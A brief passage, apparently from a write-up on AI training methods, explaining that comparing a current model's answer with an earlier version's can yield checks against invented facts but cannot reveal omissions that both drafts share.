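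The method also requires the model to base each new item on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If the current policy invents a new job for Maya and the earlier version doesn't, the comparison can produce an item against inventing facts. But if every draft leaves out the restaurant, comparing them won't reveal the omission.
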